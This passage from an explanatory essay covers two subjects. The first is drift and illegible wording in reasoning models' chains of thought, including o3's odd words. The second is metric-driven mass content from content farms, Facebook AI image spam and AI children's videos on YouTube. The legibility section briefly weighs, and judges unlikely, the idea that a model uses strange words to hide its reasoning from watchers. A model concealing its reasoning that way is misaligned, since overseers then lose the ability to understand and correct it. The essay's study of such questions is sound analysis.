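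Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose thought R1's abilities should have been tested on several hosts first, to find out which were running it properly. Jose also accepted that the GPT-4o judge had inflated some scores by penalising text that was readable but hard to follow.

Despite the concession, Jose still thinks the evidence that models make some use of illegible text is worth considering, and points out that such text could help a model even if clear reasoning would help it more. The rerun covered only R1, so it does not show how legible R1-Zero and QwQ are.

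*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave parts of 84,396 chains of thought to two weaker models and recorded how often those models then reached the correct answer. R1 also ranked well on this measure, coming third out of 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, came second to last, but its reasoning was also concise and the least repetitive. A weaker model may fail because the reasoning skips steps, so poor scores on this kind of test don't necessarily mean that the text has drifted. The same caution applies to Sullivan and Koller's experiment, which adapted this method.

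### What deleting the odd text would show

Researchers could learn more about the cause of odd text by removing it and checking whether the model still answers correctly. 1a3orn describes six possible explanations and what each predicts, four of which are in the table.

| Explanation | What the odd text does | Expected result of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Carries reasoning more efficiently than English | Accuracy falls a great deal |
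| Hitchhiking | Nothing, but it came to accompany good reasoning | Little or no change |
| Context refresh | Helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought | Accuracy falls somewhat |
| Plain drift | The same work as the English it replaced | Accuracy falls if the words carried reasoning, but rewriting them in English costs nothing |

If the odd language is a working shorthand, it should have roughly the same mix of common and rare words as human languages. If it refreshes the context, it should come in large blocks and be less common in models that can interrupt their thinking by using a tool. If it is only drift, penalising it should not reduce accuracy at all. Coding scores dropped slightly in DeepSeek's test, which is weak evidence against drift alone.

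1a3orn also suggests that habits a model learned separately may clash when one question triggers both. If so, odd text should appear mainly on unusual questions and not become much more common during training. The sixth explanation is deliberate concealment, which 1a3orn finds unlikely. If o3 used strange words to hide its thoughts, they should be most common in tests of its honesty, where it might expect people to be watching. But "marinade" was 6,943 times as common in those alignment tests as in ordinary text, and 8,344 times as common on the science questions.

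Some apparent shorthand doesn't save tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty for length, and late in long problems the model drops verbs and shortens "Dog" to "Dg". But "Dg" takes two tokens, one more than "Dog". One 92-token passage would have taken only 89 tokens with the words written out in full. The model also sometimes writes a Chinese character that makes no sense but sounds the same as the right one, a typical slip for someone typing Chinese phonetically. It therefore seems to be imitating people's hurried notes, not inventing a more efficient code.

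Meta's report is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the gibberish is useful shorthand, since gibberish usually lowered the reward. Jose's 53% drop suggests that it is useful, but cutting off a chain of thought can remove useful steps as well as the odd text, and it forces the model to answer from a kind of text it hasn't met in training. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, Jose acknowledged the second problem and favoured a version of hitchhiking in which the odd words are slightly useful. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, whatever the token means. Introns posed a similar puzzle, since removing code that did nothing could still harm an evolving population.

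A better test would try replacing the odd text with meaningless filler of the same length, replacing it with an English paraphrase, and deleting it. If filler worked as well as the original, the words would matter only for the computing time they provide. If only the paraphrase worked as well, the words would carry meaning. The test only works if someone can paraphrase the passage, which may be possible for "watchers" but not for "illusions illusions marinade".

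### Whether drift is the default

Developers have repeatedly had to prevent drift, which suggests that it is the normal result of RLVR. DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language, and Meta added its gibberish filter, but the two cases are not independent because some of CWM's earlier training data relied on R1. OpenAI reports that the meanings of terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" shifted during o3's training. Newer models do not necessarily produce cleaner reasoning text. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

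On this view, readable reasoning often suggests that the developer intervened. Claude's reasoning is the usual counterexample, but its readability may come partly from how earlier models were graded. Anthropic reportedly let graders see the reasoning of some of those models, and trained later models on text from them.

Sceptics reply that o3 is the exception. Reasoning models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and others mostly write in close to ordinary English, even those that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If rewarding only the answer regularly garbled the reasoning text, these models' text should be at least as strange as o3's. Their developers may have intervened too, but an explanation that assumes an unseen intervention whenever a model is readable is very hard to test.

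One of the researchers who studied o3's transcripts has since reported that the extreme repetition of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" came largely from later safety training, which acted directly on the reasoning text. Before that training, o3's reasoning was terse and used some words in unusual senses, but it did not get stuck in such loops. The best-known gibberish in the debate is therefore poor evidence of what happens when nobody scores the reasoning. Sceptics add that even the earlier version of o3 produced reasoning that was harder to read than that of other companies' models.

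Both sides could accept that wording and word meanings tend to shift under RLVR and that this rarely ends in gibberish. They disagree about how far the shift would go in a long training run without intervention. Model families are weak evidence because developers often start training a new model on an old one's reasoning, which can pass on good English or bad habits. R1-Zero is the closest to a clean test, since it began from a base model and its reward did not favour readable text. But its measured illegibility comes from the same paper as the R1 score that changed with the host.

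## Articles and images made in bulk for search engines and feeds

A developer who dislikes a model's reasoning text can change the reward, but publishers who depend on a search engine or a social feed optimize for a metric that another company owns and can change without warning. Demand Media planned its articles around search data, a T-shirt seller let a program combine words with almost no checking, and the operators of Facebook Pages copied whatever had drawn likes a few hours earlier. Most of what they produced was easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether it served any purpose beyond scoring well on the metric.

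### How Demand Media chose its titles

Demand Media, founded in California in 2006, published how-to articles and videos, mostly on its site eHow. Critics called such companies "content farms". MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) explains that these companies all assumed online content would make money only if they produced it on a huge scale.

Daniel Roth, who wrote about the company for *Wired* in 2009, described its process in the WNYC Studios radio interview *News Ex Machina*. In his example, software found that people were searching for "cake" and "butterfly", that advertisers paid well to appear beside those words, and that few pages covered them. A second program looked for longer searches containing both words, such as "cake decorating, butterfly, free, how to make". A proofreader turned this into "How to Make Cake Decorating Butterflies" for eight cents,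 and another changed it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating" for the same amount. A freelance writer then picked the title from the company's website and wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor earned $2.50.

The article therefore cost about $17.70. According to Demand Media's annual report for 2011 (*Form 10-K*), the company's own sites earned $15.14 per thousand page views that year. At that rate, an article covered these payments after about 1,170 views. The company expected its content to remain useful for about five years, so an article needed less than one view a day, and the company could afford to cover very obscure subjects.

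Roth put the output at about 4,000 pieces a day and said the chief executive hoped to reach a million a month. In the spring of 2010, over 10,000 freelancers produced more than 5,700 pieces a day, according to company figures quoted in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. By early 2012, eHow held more than three million articles.

### Odd titles and ordinary articles

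Some eHow titles were strange. *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*, a critical post on the search-marketing blog SEO Book, lists "How to Muffle a Fart" and "How to Get a DUI" (a drunk-driving charge). *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) mentions one about putting on a Speedo. The SEO Book post also lists both "How to Slack at Work (and not get caught)" and "How to Slack Off at Work and Not Get Caught". Two wordings of the same search can each bring in visitors, so a second article could pay for itself without telling readers anything new.

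These titles are weak evidence about the software, because it may not have chosen all of them. An ordinary user of the site seems to have written "How to Not Get an Ehow Article Erased". An article with an odd title can also be useful, and "How to Poop in the Woods" addresses a real problem for campers.

The software used the metric to choose titles, and Roth reports that its titles were worth five times as much as the ones experienced editors chose. But it estimated a title's value before anyone had written the article, so the estimate could not reflect how well the article answered the question.

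The flat fee also discouraged care. A writer who finished in half an hour earned the equivalent of $30 an hour, while one who spent two hours on research earned $7.50. Research was crowded out because it took up the writer's time and brought in no extra money. The company said editors checked each article's language, facts and references, which helps to explain why the results were readable and rarely incoherent, though often poor. Roth called some of the articles and videos worthless and others pretty good, such as a seven-step guide to getting rid of wasps in a swimming pool.

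Feedback on finished work was slow. To decide where to invest, the company grouped everything it had published in a quarter and calculated the group's annual rate of return. For example, an $18 article that brings in $6 a year for five years returns about 20% a year. At 5,700 pieces a day, a quarter's output came to about half a million, so the average return could be good even if many of the articles were useless.

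Richard Rosenblatt, the chief executive, denied that the company was flooding the internet with unwanted material. "People actually want the information and we are providing it," he told the technology writer Om Malik, adding that 50,000 people a month searched for ways to make detergent at home. If an article attracted 1% of those searches, it would get 500 views a month and cover its cost in less than three months.

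Rosenblatt's figure is good evidence that people wanted an answer, but not that they got a good one. Searchers click on a result before they read it, and some advertisers pay whenever an ad is displayed, whether or not the article helps. Where an advertiser paid only for clicks, a disappointed reader might even have been worth more than a satisfied one.

### Google changes the test

In February 2011, Google changed how it ranked search results in the United States, noticeably affecting 11.8% of searches. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change was meant to lower the ranking of sites that added little value, copied from others or were "just not very useful", and to raise those with original content such as research and in-depth reporting. Google called the change Panda in *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

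Google compared Panda's results with data from a new browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda hadn't used those data, yet it affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. A block is probably better evidence of a site's quality than a click, because people often block a site after seeing what is on it.

eHow did well at first. According to Fortune's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update* (2011), its score on an index of search visibility compiled by the consultancy Sistrix rose from 270 to 310, while competitors such as Mahalo lost ground. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to English-language searches worldwide, started to use the data on blocked sites in some clear cases, and applied the change to more obscure low-quality sites. The new signals affected only about 2% of American searches, but eHow was now among the losers.

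Estimates of the damage varied. Adweek's *Demand Media* reports Sistrix's figure for eHow and Demand Media's reply that outside estimates were "significantly overstated". Search Engine Land's *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%* reports traffic measurements, and Benton's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* gives visitor numbers over a longer period. Mangalindan reports the company's own figure.

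| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| eHow's visibility in Google results (Sistrix) | 66% |
| Google traffic to all Demand Media sites (Hitwise) | 40% |
| Google traffic to eHow (Hitwise) | 29% |
| Search referrals (Demand Media) | 20% |
| eHow's US visitors, March 2011 to September 2013 (comScore) | 34% |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a site can lose prominence in many searches that brought it few visitors. The company's revenue still rose from $253 million in 2010 to $325 million in 2011, helped by its separate domain name business and a good start to the year. Its shares first sold at $17 in January 2011, closed as high as $24.57, and later closed as low as $5.62.

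Demand Media responded by removing some of its content, at an accounting cost of $5.9 million. It also planned to publish fewer short articles on eHow and to spend more on material that the algorithm had not chosen. This suggests that the old ranking had kept the company producing so many short articles, although the evidence comes from a single company. Google made several changes at once in April, so the traffic figures can't show whether readers' blocks hurt eHow.

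### Slogans that nobody checked

Demand Media paid for every article, including those with bad titles, but a print-on-demand seller pays almost nothing for a bad design because it lists a picture of the product and makes the product only when somebody orders it.

In March 2013, shoppers on Amazon's British site found T-shirts with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Hit Her" and others that encouraged rape. The seller, an American company called Solid Gold Bomb, apologised and withdrew them. Its founder, Michael Fowler, said that a program had generated variations on the wartime poster "Keep Calm and Carry On" from a list of words that the company had not checked properly. The company had an interest in showing that it had not written the slogans deliberately, but his explanation fits the shirts, which repeated one phrase with different verbs.

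A hypothetical program that combines 700 verbs with six endings, such as "on", "her" and "a lot", would fill a catalogue with 4,200 slogans. Offering each slogan in ten colours and five sizes would give 210,000 listings. Nobody would read that many listings, but one person could read all the slogans in under six hours, at five seconds per slogan.

This was nearly pure blind variation, since the program had no information about what would sell or what the words meant. The fixed phrase kept the slogans legible, so the failure was in their meaning. By Fowler's account, the program built slogans from a word list and did not base new ones on those that had sold, so selection played almost no part. The shirts therefore show what a generator produces when nobody removes the failures, not that selection by a metric produces nonsense. Selection by sales might have made the catalogue more sensible,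 since few people would buy the worst slogans, but an unsold listing cost so little that the seller had no commercial reason to remove it.

The defence that such goods meet a real demand is partly fair, since someone with an unusual hobby may find a shirt that no shop would stock. But it doesn't excuse the offensive slogans, which anyone reading quickly through the list would have caught.

### Shrimp Jesus and the kitchens

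Image generators made a new picture almost as easy to make as a new T-shirt listing, and Facebook provided the selection that the T-shirt seller lacked. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles for businesses, groups and causes) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681. One picture of a kitchen with slightly misshapen stove knobs was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views.

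The best-known images are from the "Shrimp Jesus" series, which merges Jesus with a crustacean and repeatedly went viral, according to 404 Media's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*. DiResta and Goldstein found a crab version, worshipped by other crabs, that was captioned "Made it with my own hands!" and drew 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments.

The caption makes no sense there, but variants of it were common on pictures of people posing with woodwork or drawings they had supposedly made. Somebody probably copied it from posts that had done well. This may be a case of hitchhiking, but the caption may also have attracted comments itself. The published figures aren't enough to separate its effect from the crab's.

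Houses or cabins were a common theme on 43 of the Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. Crustaceans were not typical. Pages often posted a few dozen snow carvings in the same style, then a few dozen watermelon carvings or plates of sushi. Most of these pictures were false but easy to understand.

The sample may overstate how odd the images were. DiResta and Goldstein identified AI images partly by errors such as a third hand, so they were likely to miss Pages whose operators removed faulty pictures. They also chose the Pages by hand and warn that the sample may not represent Facebook as a whole.

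### How operators copied what paid

The operators' method was close to an evolutionary algorithm run by people. In *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images*, Willison (2023) summarises a 404 Media report that operators used AI to make hundreds of variants of popular pictures. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, they posted dozens of images a day, sometimes dozens an hour. Some Pages sent viewers to websites full of advertisements, and others earned bonuses directly from Facebook.

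404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes a Hindi-language YouTube tutorial by Gyan Abhishek, who teaches viewers to imitate successful Pages. One of his examples, a picture of an emaciated man being eaten by insects, got 700 likes within two to four hours. He says it must have earned $100, though the rate he gives for Facebook's payments, $100 per 1,000 likes, would make it $70. Futurism reports a rate of $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes, which would make it between $2 and $7. Even a few dollars per picture could make the method worthwhile for someone who produces dozens of free images a day.

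Abhishek then points to a house shaped like a mushroom and says that the more unusual the picture, the more engagement it gets. If he is right, selection favours strangeness directly. Strange pictures also reached a wider audience because Facebook was showing people more posts from accounts they didn't follow. DiResta and Goldstein found that these recommended posts rose from 8% of views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Michigan Public's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why* (2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, as saying that recommended posts make up about 30% of users' feeds.

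404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares mass posting to guessing a PIN by trying every number. The comparison captures the volume but understates how much operators learn. Unlike Cziko's bank-card thief, who can't build on a wrong guess, an operator whose post gets 700 likes can build on it the same afternoon. Demand Media, by contrast, needed months of advertising income to judge a quarter's articles.

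Several observers think the pictures became stranger over time. 404 Media's reporter says in *Facebook’s AI Spam Isn’t the ‘Dead Internet’* that he watched them go from slightly altered versions of real photographs to "the completely bizarre and obviously fake". Brian Penny, a writer who tracked AI images on Facebook for nearly two years, told Michigan Public much the same. Abhishek's rule would predict this trend.

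But both men were looking for bizarre pictures, and Facebook tends to recommend more of whatever a person looks at. DiResta and Goldstein saw this in their own feeds, which filled with AI images as they did their research. Better evidence would come from a random sample of posts from each month, rated for strangeness by people who did not know the dates.

Copying a successful format did not guarantee an audience. Willison (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, notes that 404 Media's reporter failed when he set up his own Page with prompts from the tutorials, including one for an elderly woman celebrating her 104th birthday with a "realistic jesus". A single failure proves little, but tutorials mostly show successes, and the number of Pages that never found an audience is unknown.

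Part of the score was also fake. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, and some operators had stolen their Pages. One Page, which had belonged to a rock band and had about 9,400 followers, became "Life Nature" at the end of December 2023. It gained more than 300,000 followers in about a week, though it had posted too little to explain the jump. Fake followers exploit the metric because they make a Page look popular without anyone having liked its pictures.

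### Whether anyone wanted the pictures

Picbreeder's users also selected pictures, and they produced skulls and butterflies. The difference may be that a Picbreeder user who chose a picture had to look at its offspring next, and so had a reason to choose one worth developing, whereas a Facebook user can react to a picture in a second and never think about it again. Some commenters warned that the picture was fake, but their comments counted towards the post's total engagement just as praise did.

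The image generator had learned from existing pictures, so even an absurd request produced a recognisable crab and Jesus. Only the combination was incoherent, and it isn't clear that this was a defect. DiResta and Goldstein suggest that Shrimp Jesus was perhaps an obvious artistic fantasy, and people may have shared it because they found it funny.

Such material is now commonly called "AI slop". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who helped popularise the word "slop" but did not coin it, tried to restrict it to unwanted AI-generated content. A reader then asked him how a picture with hundreds of thousands of likes could be unwanted. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, avoided this difficulty by defining the word in terms of low quality and mass production.

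The reader's question is a stronger version of Rosenblatt's defence, because Facebook users see a picture before liking it, while search users click on an article before reading it. However, some likes came from bots. 404 Media calls Facebook a "zombie internet" in which automated accounts and people respond to the same posts, and nobody outside the company can easily tell how many of the likes came from people.

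Many of the people who did respond had also misunderstood the pictures. They congratulated children who did not exist on paintings nobody had made. Their comments show that they wanted to encourage a real child. The pictures drew responses by appealing to that wish but could not satisfy it. On this measure, the plausible pictures are worse than the bizarre ones, because a viewer is much more likely to believe in a kitchen or a birthday cake than in a crab with the face of Jesus.

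### New rules

Meta told DiResta and Goldstein in April 2024 that it had acted against inauthentic behaviour on the Pages in their report and demoted the clickbait websites they promoted. It also planned to start labelling AI images in May. Labels address deception but don't make a popular picture less profitable to copy. Checking individual posts was also slow. Facebook marked one viral image as false after the fact-checking group Congo Check investigated it, but dozens of similar pictures on other Pages had no label.

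In 2025 Meta moved closer to changing the score. In April it said that accounts using certain spam tactics, including captions unrelated to the picture, would lose their income from Facebook and reach only their own followers. In July it announced similar penalties for accounts that repeatedly reused other people's work. YouTube, which had similar trouble with keyword-stuffed titles, has its own rules.

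Strange material still found huge audiences that year. 404 Media's article on brute-force posting describes an AI-generated video with 362 million views on Instagram, which Meta also owns, in which a creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then a giraffe. Neither of Meta's new rules would necessarily apply to it, because a video can be original and accurately captioned and still make no sense. The April rule could penalise "Made it with my own hands!" under a picture of a crab, but an operator could comply by changing only the caption.

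## Children's videos on YouTube from surprise eggs to AI generation

An adult who watches a creature turn into a giraffe knows it makes no sense and may keep watching for that reason, but a toddler can't make that judgement. YouTube still counts the toddler's view. Parents often pick the first video by its title and autoplay picks the rest, so a video can get many views without anyone checking whether it makes sense.

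### Surprise eggs and Finger Families

The British artist and writer James Bridle wrote the best-known account of these videos. *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017) starts with surprise-egg videos, in which a pair of hands unwraps eggs with toys inside. One channel had posted 4,426 videos, mostly of this kind, with just under six billion views in total, or about 1.3 million per video. In a 2018 talk, *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, Bridle reported that a search for "surprise eggs" returned 10 million results. The videos bore most adults, but they are easy to follow because each egg hides something that the hands then reveal.

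When a format like this succeeded, other producers made thousands of versions and packed the titles with popular terms so that the videos would appear in more searches and recommendations. One egg video's title included Play-Doh, Peppa Pig, *Cars*, Minecraft and the Smurfs.

The Finger Family song, in which each finger is a member of a family, spread the same way. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions on YouTube, a figure that probably comes from the site's rough estimate of the number of search results. Bounce Patrol Kids, an Australian group with real actors and professional production, released about one video a week, including Finger Family songs about farm animals, safari animals, Halloween and Batman. Bridle said that "even if you're a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine". But the group mostly changed the theme and kept the song, so each video still made sense.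 Another channel, Videogyan 3D Rhymes, used stock animation instead of actors and had more than twice as many subscribers as Bounce Patrol Kids.

### One title taken apart

Bridle searched for "finger family" in a private browser window, so that earlier searches wouldn't affect the results, and found a video from a channel called BABYFUN TV near the top. It shows the heads of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* landing on the wrong bodies while the Finger Family song plays. Agnes, a little girl from *Despicable Me*, cries when a head and a body don't match and cheers when they do. The table lists the phrases in the video's title in order.

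| Phrase | What it refers to | What it probably helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Heads | The matching game | Searches for the game, and a place beside similar videos |
| Disney | The *Aladdin* characters | Searches for the brand |
| Wrong Ears, Wrong Legs | Variants of the game | Other wordings of the same search |
| Kids | The audience | Searches by parents |
| Learn Colors | A popular type of lesson | Searches by parents, and a place beside educational videos |
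| Finger Family | The song | The search in which Bridle found the video |
| 2017 | The year | Searches for recent videos |
| Nursery Rhymes | The type of song | A place beside the large nursery-rhyme channels |

Only the Finger Family row is based on an actual search; the others are inferred from how the site worked. Bridle writes that producers were trying to get their videos into search results, the sidebar and the "up next" queue. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) describe the title as an important factor in whether YouTube recommends a video alongside others for toddlers. Neither source quantifies the effect of any single phrase.

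The title is gibberish as a sentence, but most of its phrases describe something in the video. The exception may be "Learn Colors", because Bridle's description mentions no lesson about colours. The title resembles the garbled prompts that improved a language model's results, since it had to work for software as well as people.

### What Bridle could not tell

The title alone can't confirm that the video was automated, because a person can paste together a list of popular searches as easily as a program can. Bridle wrote that it did, but says repeatedly elsewhere in the essay that it is impossible to tell where the automation starts and ends. A friend who worked in digital video told Bridle that a studio of perhaps half a dozen people could make such animations from existing character models and recorded movements. In *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children*, Bridle suggests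 that some videos came from random title generators, and that many others showed real people acting out whatever seemed likely to be recommended.

The audience figures are also doubtful. Bridle thought that bots had made, watched and commented on a huge number of the videos, but gave no measurement. Small children who replay the same video also raise the view count, so even a total without bot views is a poor measure of how many children were watching.

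Bridle's history of the "Wrong Heads" game is also a guess. Bridle imagined that a harmless original made enough children laugh to climb the rankings, and that other producers then combined it with other popular elements. But BABYFUN TV had only 170 subscribers and very few views, so viewers can't have selected its video. The video probably ranked high because its title matched the search, and any selection by views had acted on the earlier videos it borrowed its parts from. Bridle answers that thousands of such small channels add up to a large audience, which is plausible but doesn't explain how this video came to look as it did.

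### Elsagate

Some of the videos were much worse. In one imitation of a Peppa Pig episode, the dentist more or less tortures Peppa, who then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and performs a dance about colours. The 2017 scandal over videos that put familiar characters into violent or sexual scenes became known as "Elsagate", after the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that uploaders tagged the videos with terms such as "education" and "fun" to get past filters.

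Papadamou and colleagues conducted the first large study of such videos. They took search terms from two Reddit forums, one about Elsagate and one that listed full cartoons, and added samples of random and popular videos. Three people labelled each of 4,797 videos, of which 929 were disturbing, meaning that they targeted children aged one to five but contained unsuitable material. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, with an accuracy of 84.3%, and used it to sort the rest of the collection. They also simulated a toddler's browsing by picking one of the top ten search results at random and following ten random recommendations, and used the classifier to check the videos they reached.

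| Starting point | Inappropriate videos in the collection | Simulated sessions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Elsagate-related searches | 1.05% of 233,337 | 3.5% (with offensive words removed from the searches) |
| Other children's searches | 0.45% of 154,957 | 1.3% |

The paper's abstract says that young children are likely to come across disturbing videos, which overstates the result for a single session. But if each session carries an independent 1.3% risk, a child who has one session a day for 30 days has about a one-in-three chance of seeing an inappropriate video.

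The classifier also missed many disturbing videos. Papadamou and colleagues checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed as appropriate during the simulated sessions and found that 1.6% were disturbing. If that sample is representative, the classifier missed about 2,800 and caught fewer than 300. But the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on about five disturbing videos in the sample.

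The study measured unsuitability rather than incoherence. Its definition of "disturbing" includes injections, insect attacks and children hitting each other, all of which can appear in a coherent story. A nonsensical head-swapping video could also count as suitable.

### What YouTube changed from 2017 to 2020

Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, told Gioino that YouTube responded to Elsagate by removing 150,000 videos and several hundred channels. But by May 2019, only 20.5% of the videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing were offline, compared with 9.65% of the suitable ones, and uploaders may have deleted some of these themselves. The disturbing videos had been on the site for 942 days on average, so lack of time doesn't explain why most stayed up. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), a follow-up study of the channels, shows examples that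 were still available in May 2022.

In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle American charges that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020, uploaders had to say whether a video was made for children, and YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on those that were. This reduced the income per view equally for careful lessons and head-swapping videos. If anything, lower income per view favours whoever can make videos most cheaply.

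### Videos made with AI

Generative AI further cut the cost of making videos. In *Slop for Kids*, Mintz and Bozzi (2025) collected English and Portuguese videos from 2022 to 2024 and found a growing number of AI-generated videos for children. They searched for videos that mentioned both AI and children, so they would have missed producers who didn't mention using AI.

By 2026, some channels were posting thousands of videos a year. *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Sullivan, 2026) describes Jo Jo Funland, which posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day, while *Sesame Street* had posted about 3,900 in 20 years. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites a report by the Spanish newspaper *El País* on an account that opened on April 5, 2025 and uploaded more than 4,000 videos in roughly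 a year.

Many of these videos show one thing turning into another. In the *El País* example, two children cross a road and one of them becomes a balloon and floats away. In another video, a wolf cub hatches from an egg, followed by a tiger cub and a baby goat. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a horse with two arms and four legs that also hatches from an egg. Landymore reproduces stills in Futurism, including one from a lesson on the letter R in which a rhino has become a dump truck.

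Some of the errors have ordinary technical causes. In a song about the 50 American states, the voice correctly sings "Louisiana jazz" but the subtitle reads "Louggisslia jazz", so the mistake must have come from whatever put the text on the screen. In a song about riding in a car, the children's hair and clothes change from shot to shot, probably because the producer generated each shot separately. The same song teaches that "green means right", and the children ride in the front without seatbelts.

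A person checking the videos would have caught all of these errors. If Jo Jo Funland's videos averaged three minutes, one person could have watched a day's output in two and a half hours. But corrected subtitles would probably not have brought in more views, so the channel had little reason to pay someone to check.

### How large the audience is

A speaker at a Brookings (2026) event summarised the advice in YouTube tutorials on making children's videos with AI as "Just make them at scale and something will trend". According to 张, some accounts also test different thumbnails, characters and images and keep the combinations that get the most views. This is blind variation with selection by a metric, though 张's report doesn't give the accounts' results.

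Most of the videos seem to get few views. Engelbrecht, in *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, found that Jo Jo Funland had 7,770 videos and about 3.1 million total views on January 20, 2026. That is an average of about 400 views per video, compared with 1.3 million for the surprise-egg channel. The car song, with nearly 50,000 views, was one of the rare hits.

*AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say* (Bharadia, 2025) reports a Guardian analysis which found that nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated videos. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, identified 278 popular channels devoted to low-quality AI videos. It put their total views at 63 billion and estimated that they earn more than $100 million a year. These figures cover videos for all ages.

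Kapwing is also the source of the widely quoted claim that about a fifth of YouTube's feed is low-quality AI video. Burg explains in *The Quiet Spread Of AI-Generated 'Brainrot' Across Social Media* that the company opened one new account and found that 21% of the first 500 short videos were AI-generated. One new account can't represent everyone's YouTube feed, and it is even weaker evidence of what children see.

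The Times investigation more closely reproduced what a child might see. Its reporters watched a popular children's channel and then scrolled through the recommended short videos for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after they watched "Wheels on the Bus" on the CoComelon channel, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. They checked each video by eye and also used an AI detector. They published the share for only that session, which may not have been typical.

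### Effects on children

Very young children make up a substantial part of the audience. The Express Tribune cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American parents with a child under two said the child watched YouTube, and about a third said the child watched it every day.

Specialists in child development worry that a video in which a goat hatches from an egg may teach something false to toddlers, who are still learning how balls roll and where animals come from. Rachel Barr, a psychologist at Georgetown University, told the Times that short videos move too fast for children under five and rarely have time for a story. Engelbrecht, who has worked on *Sesame Street*, told Sullivan that contradictory lessons slow children's learning. The Canadian Paediatric Society (2026) advises parents to avoid AI-generated media for preschoolers.

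None of these warnings comes from an experiment with AI videos. In August 2026, news outlets reported in headlines that AI slop was causing cognitive decline and violent tendencies in children. Their source was *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), an essay on TikTok videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables mutilate each other. The Next Web pointed out in *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* that Pugnana tested no children, had no control group, and said only that the videos "may" make violence seem normal.

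In a simple experiment, researchers could show one group of three-year-olds an AI-generated alphabet video with its errors, show another group the same video with the errors corrected, and test both on the letters a week later. This would measure how the mistakes affect one lesson. Testing the larger claims about attention and brain development would require studies that follow children for years and separate the effect of incoherent videos from the effect of watching a lot of video of any kind.

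### YouTube's rules in 2026 and the people they caught

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views in January 2026. When journalists asked about particular channels, YouTube stopped five that the Times had named from earning advertising money and kept them off YouTube Kids, its separate app for children, and it terminated seven more after Sullivan's article. Franz called this a "Band-Aid approach" because it dealt with the channels that happened to get press coverage.

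Most AI videos for small children didn't need a label, because they were animated and YouTube required uploaders to disclose only realistic AI content. In April, more than 200 organisations and experts asked the company to label all AI content and to ban it from YouTube Kids. YouTube replied that it already limited AI content in the app to a small set of high-quality channels and was developing labels for the app.

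McClure (2026), in *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy*, reports that YouTube still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules but won't pay some of the people who make them. Withholding payment from a channel is a better way to counter this business than removing videos one at a time, because a producer with thousands of failures depends on the income from a few hits. But many of these producers are anonymous and could start again under another name.

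YouTube also began testing a survey in which viewers rate on a five-point scale whether a video is AI slop. This measures quality more directly than a view count does, because viewers have to judge the video. But a two-year-old can't answer the survey, and a parent who was cooking dinner may not have seen the video.

People who make videos without AI say the campaign has hurt them too. "Faceless" channels, whose creators never appear on screen, existed long before AI video, but Constantin reports that YouTube's recommendations now favour on-camera hosts. The presence of a host is a poor test of whether a video makes sense. Most animation has no host, and Toy Freaks, one of the most disturbing channels in Bridle's essay, starred a real father and his daughters.

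### Why the videos look like this

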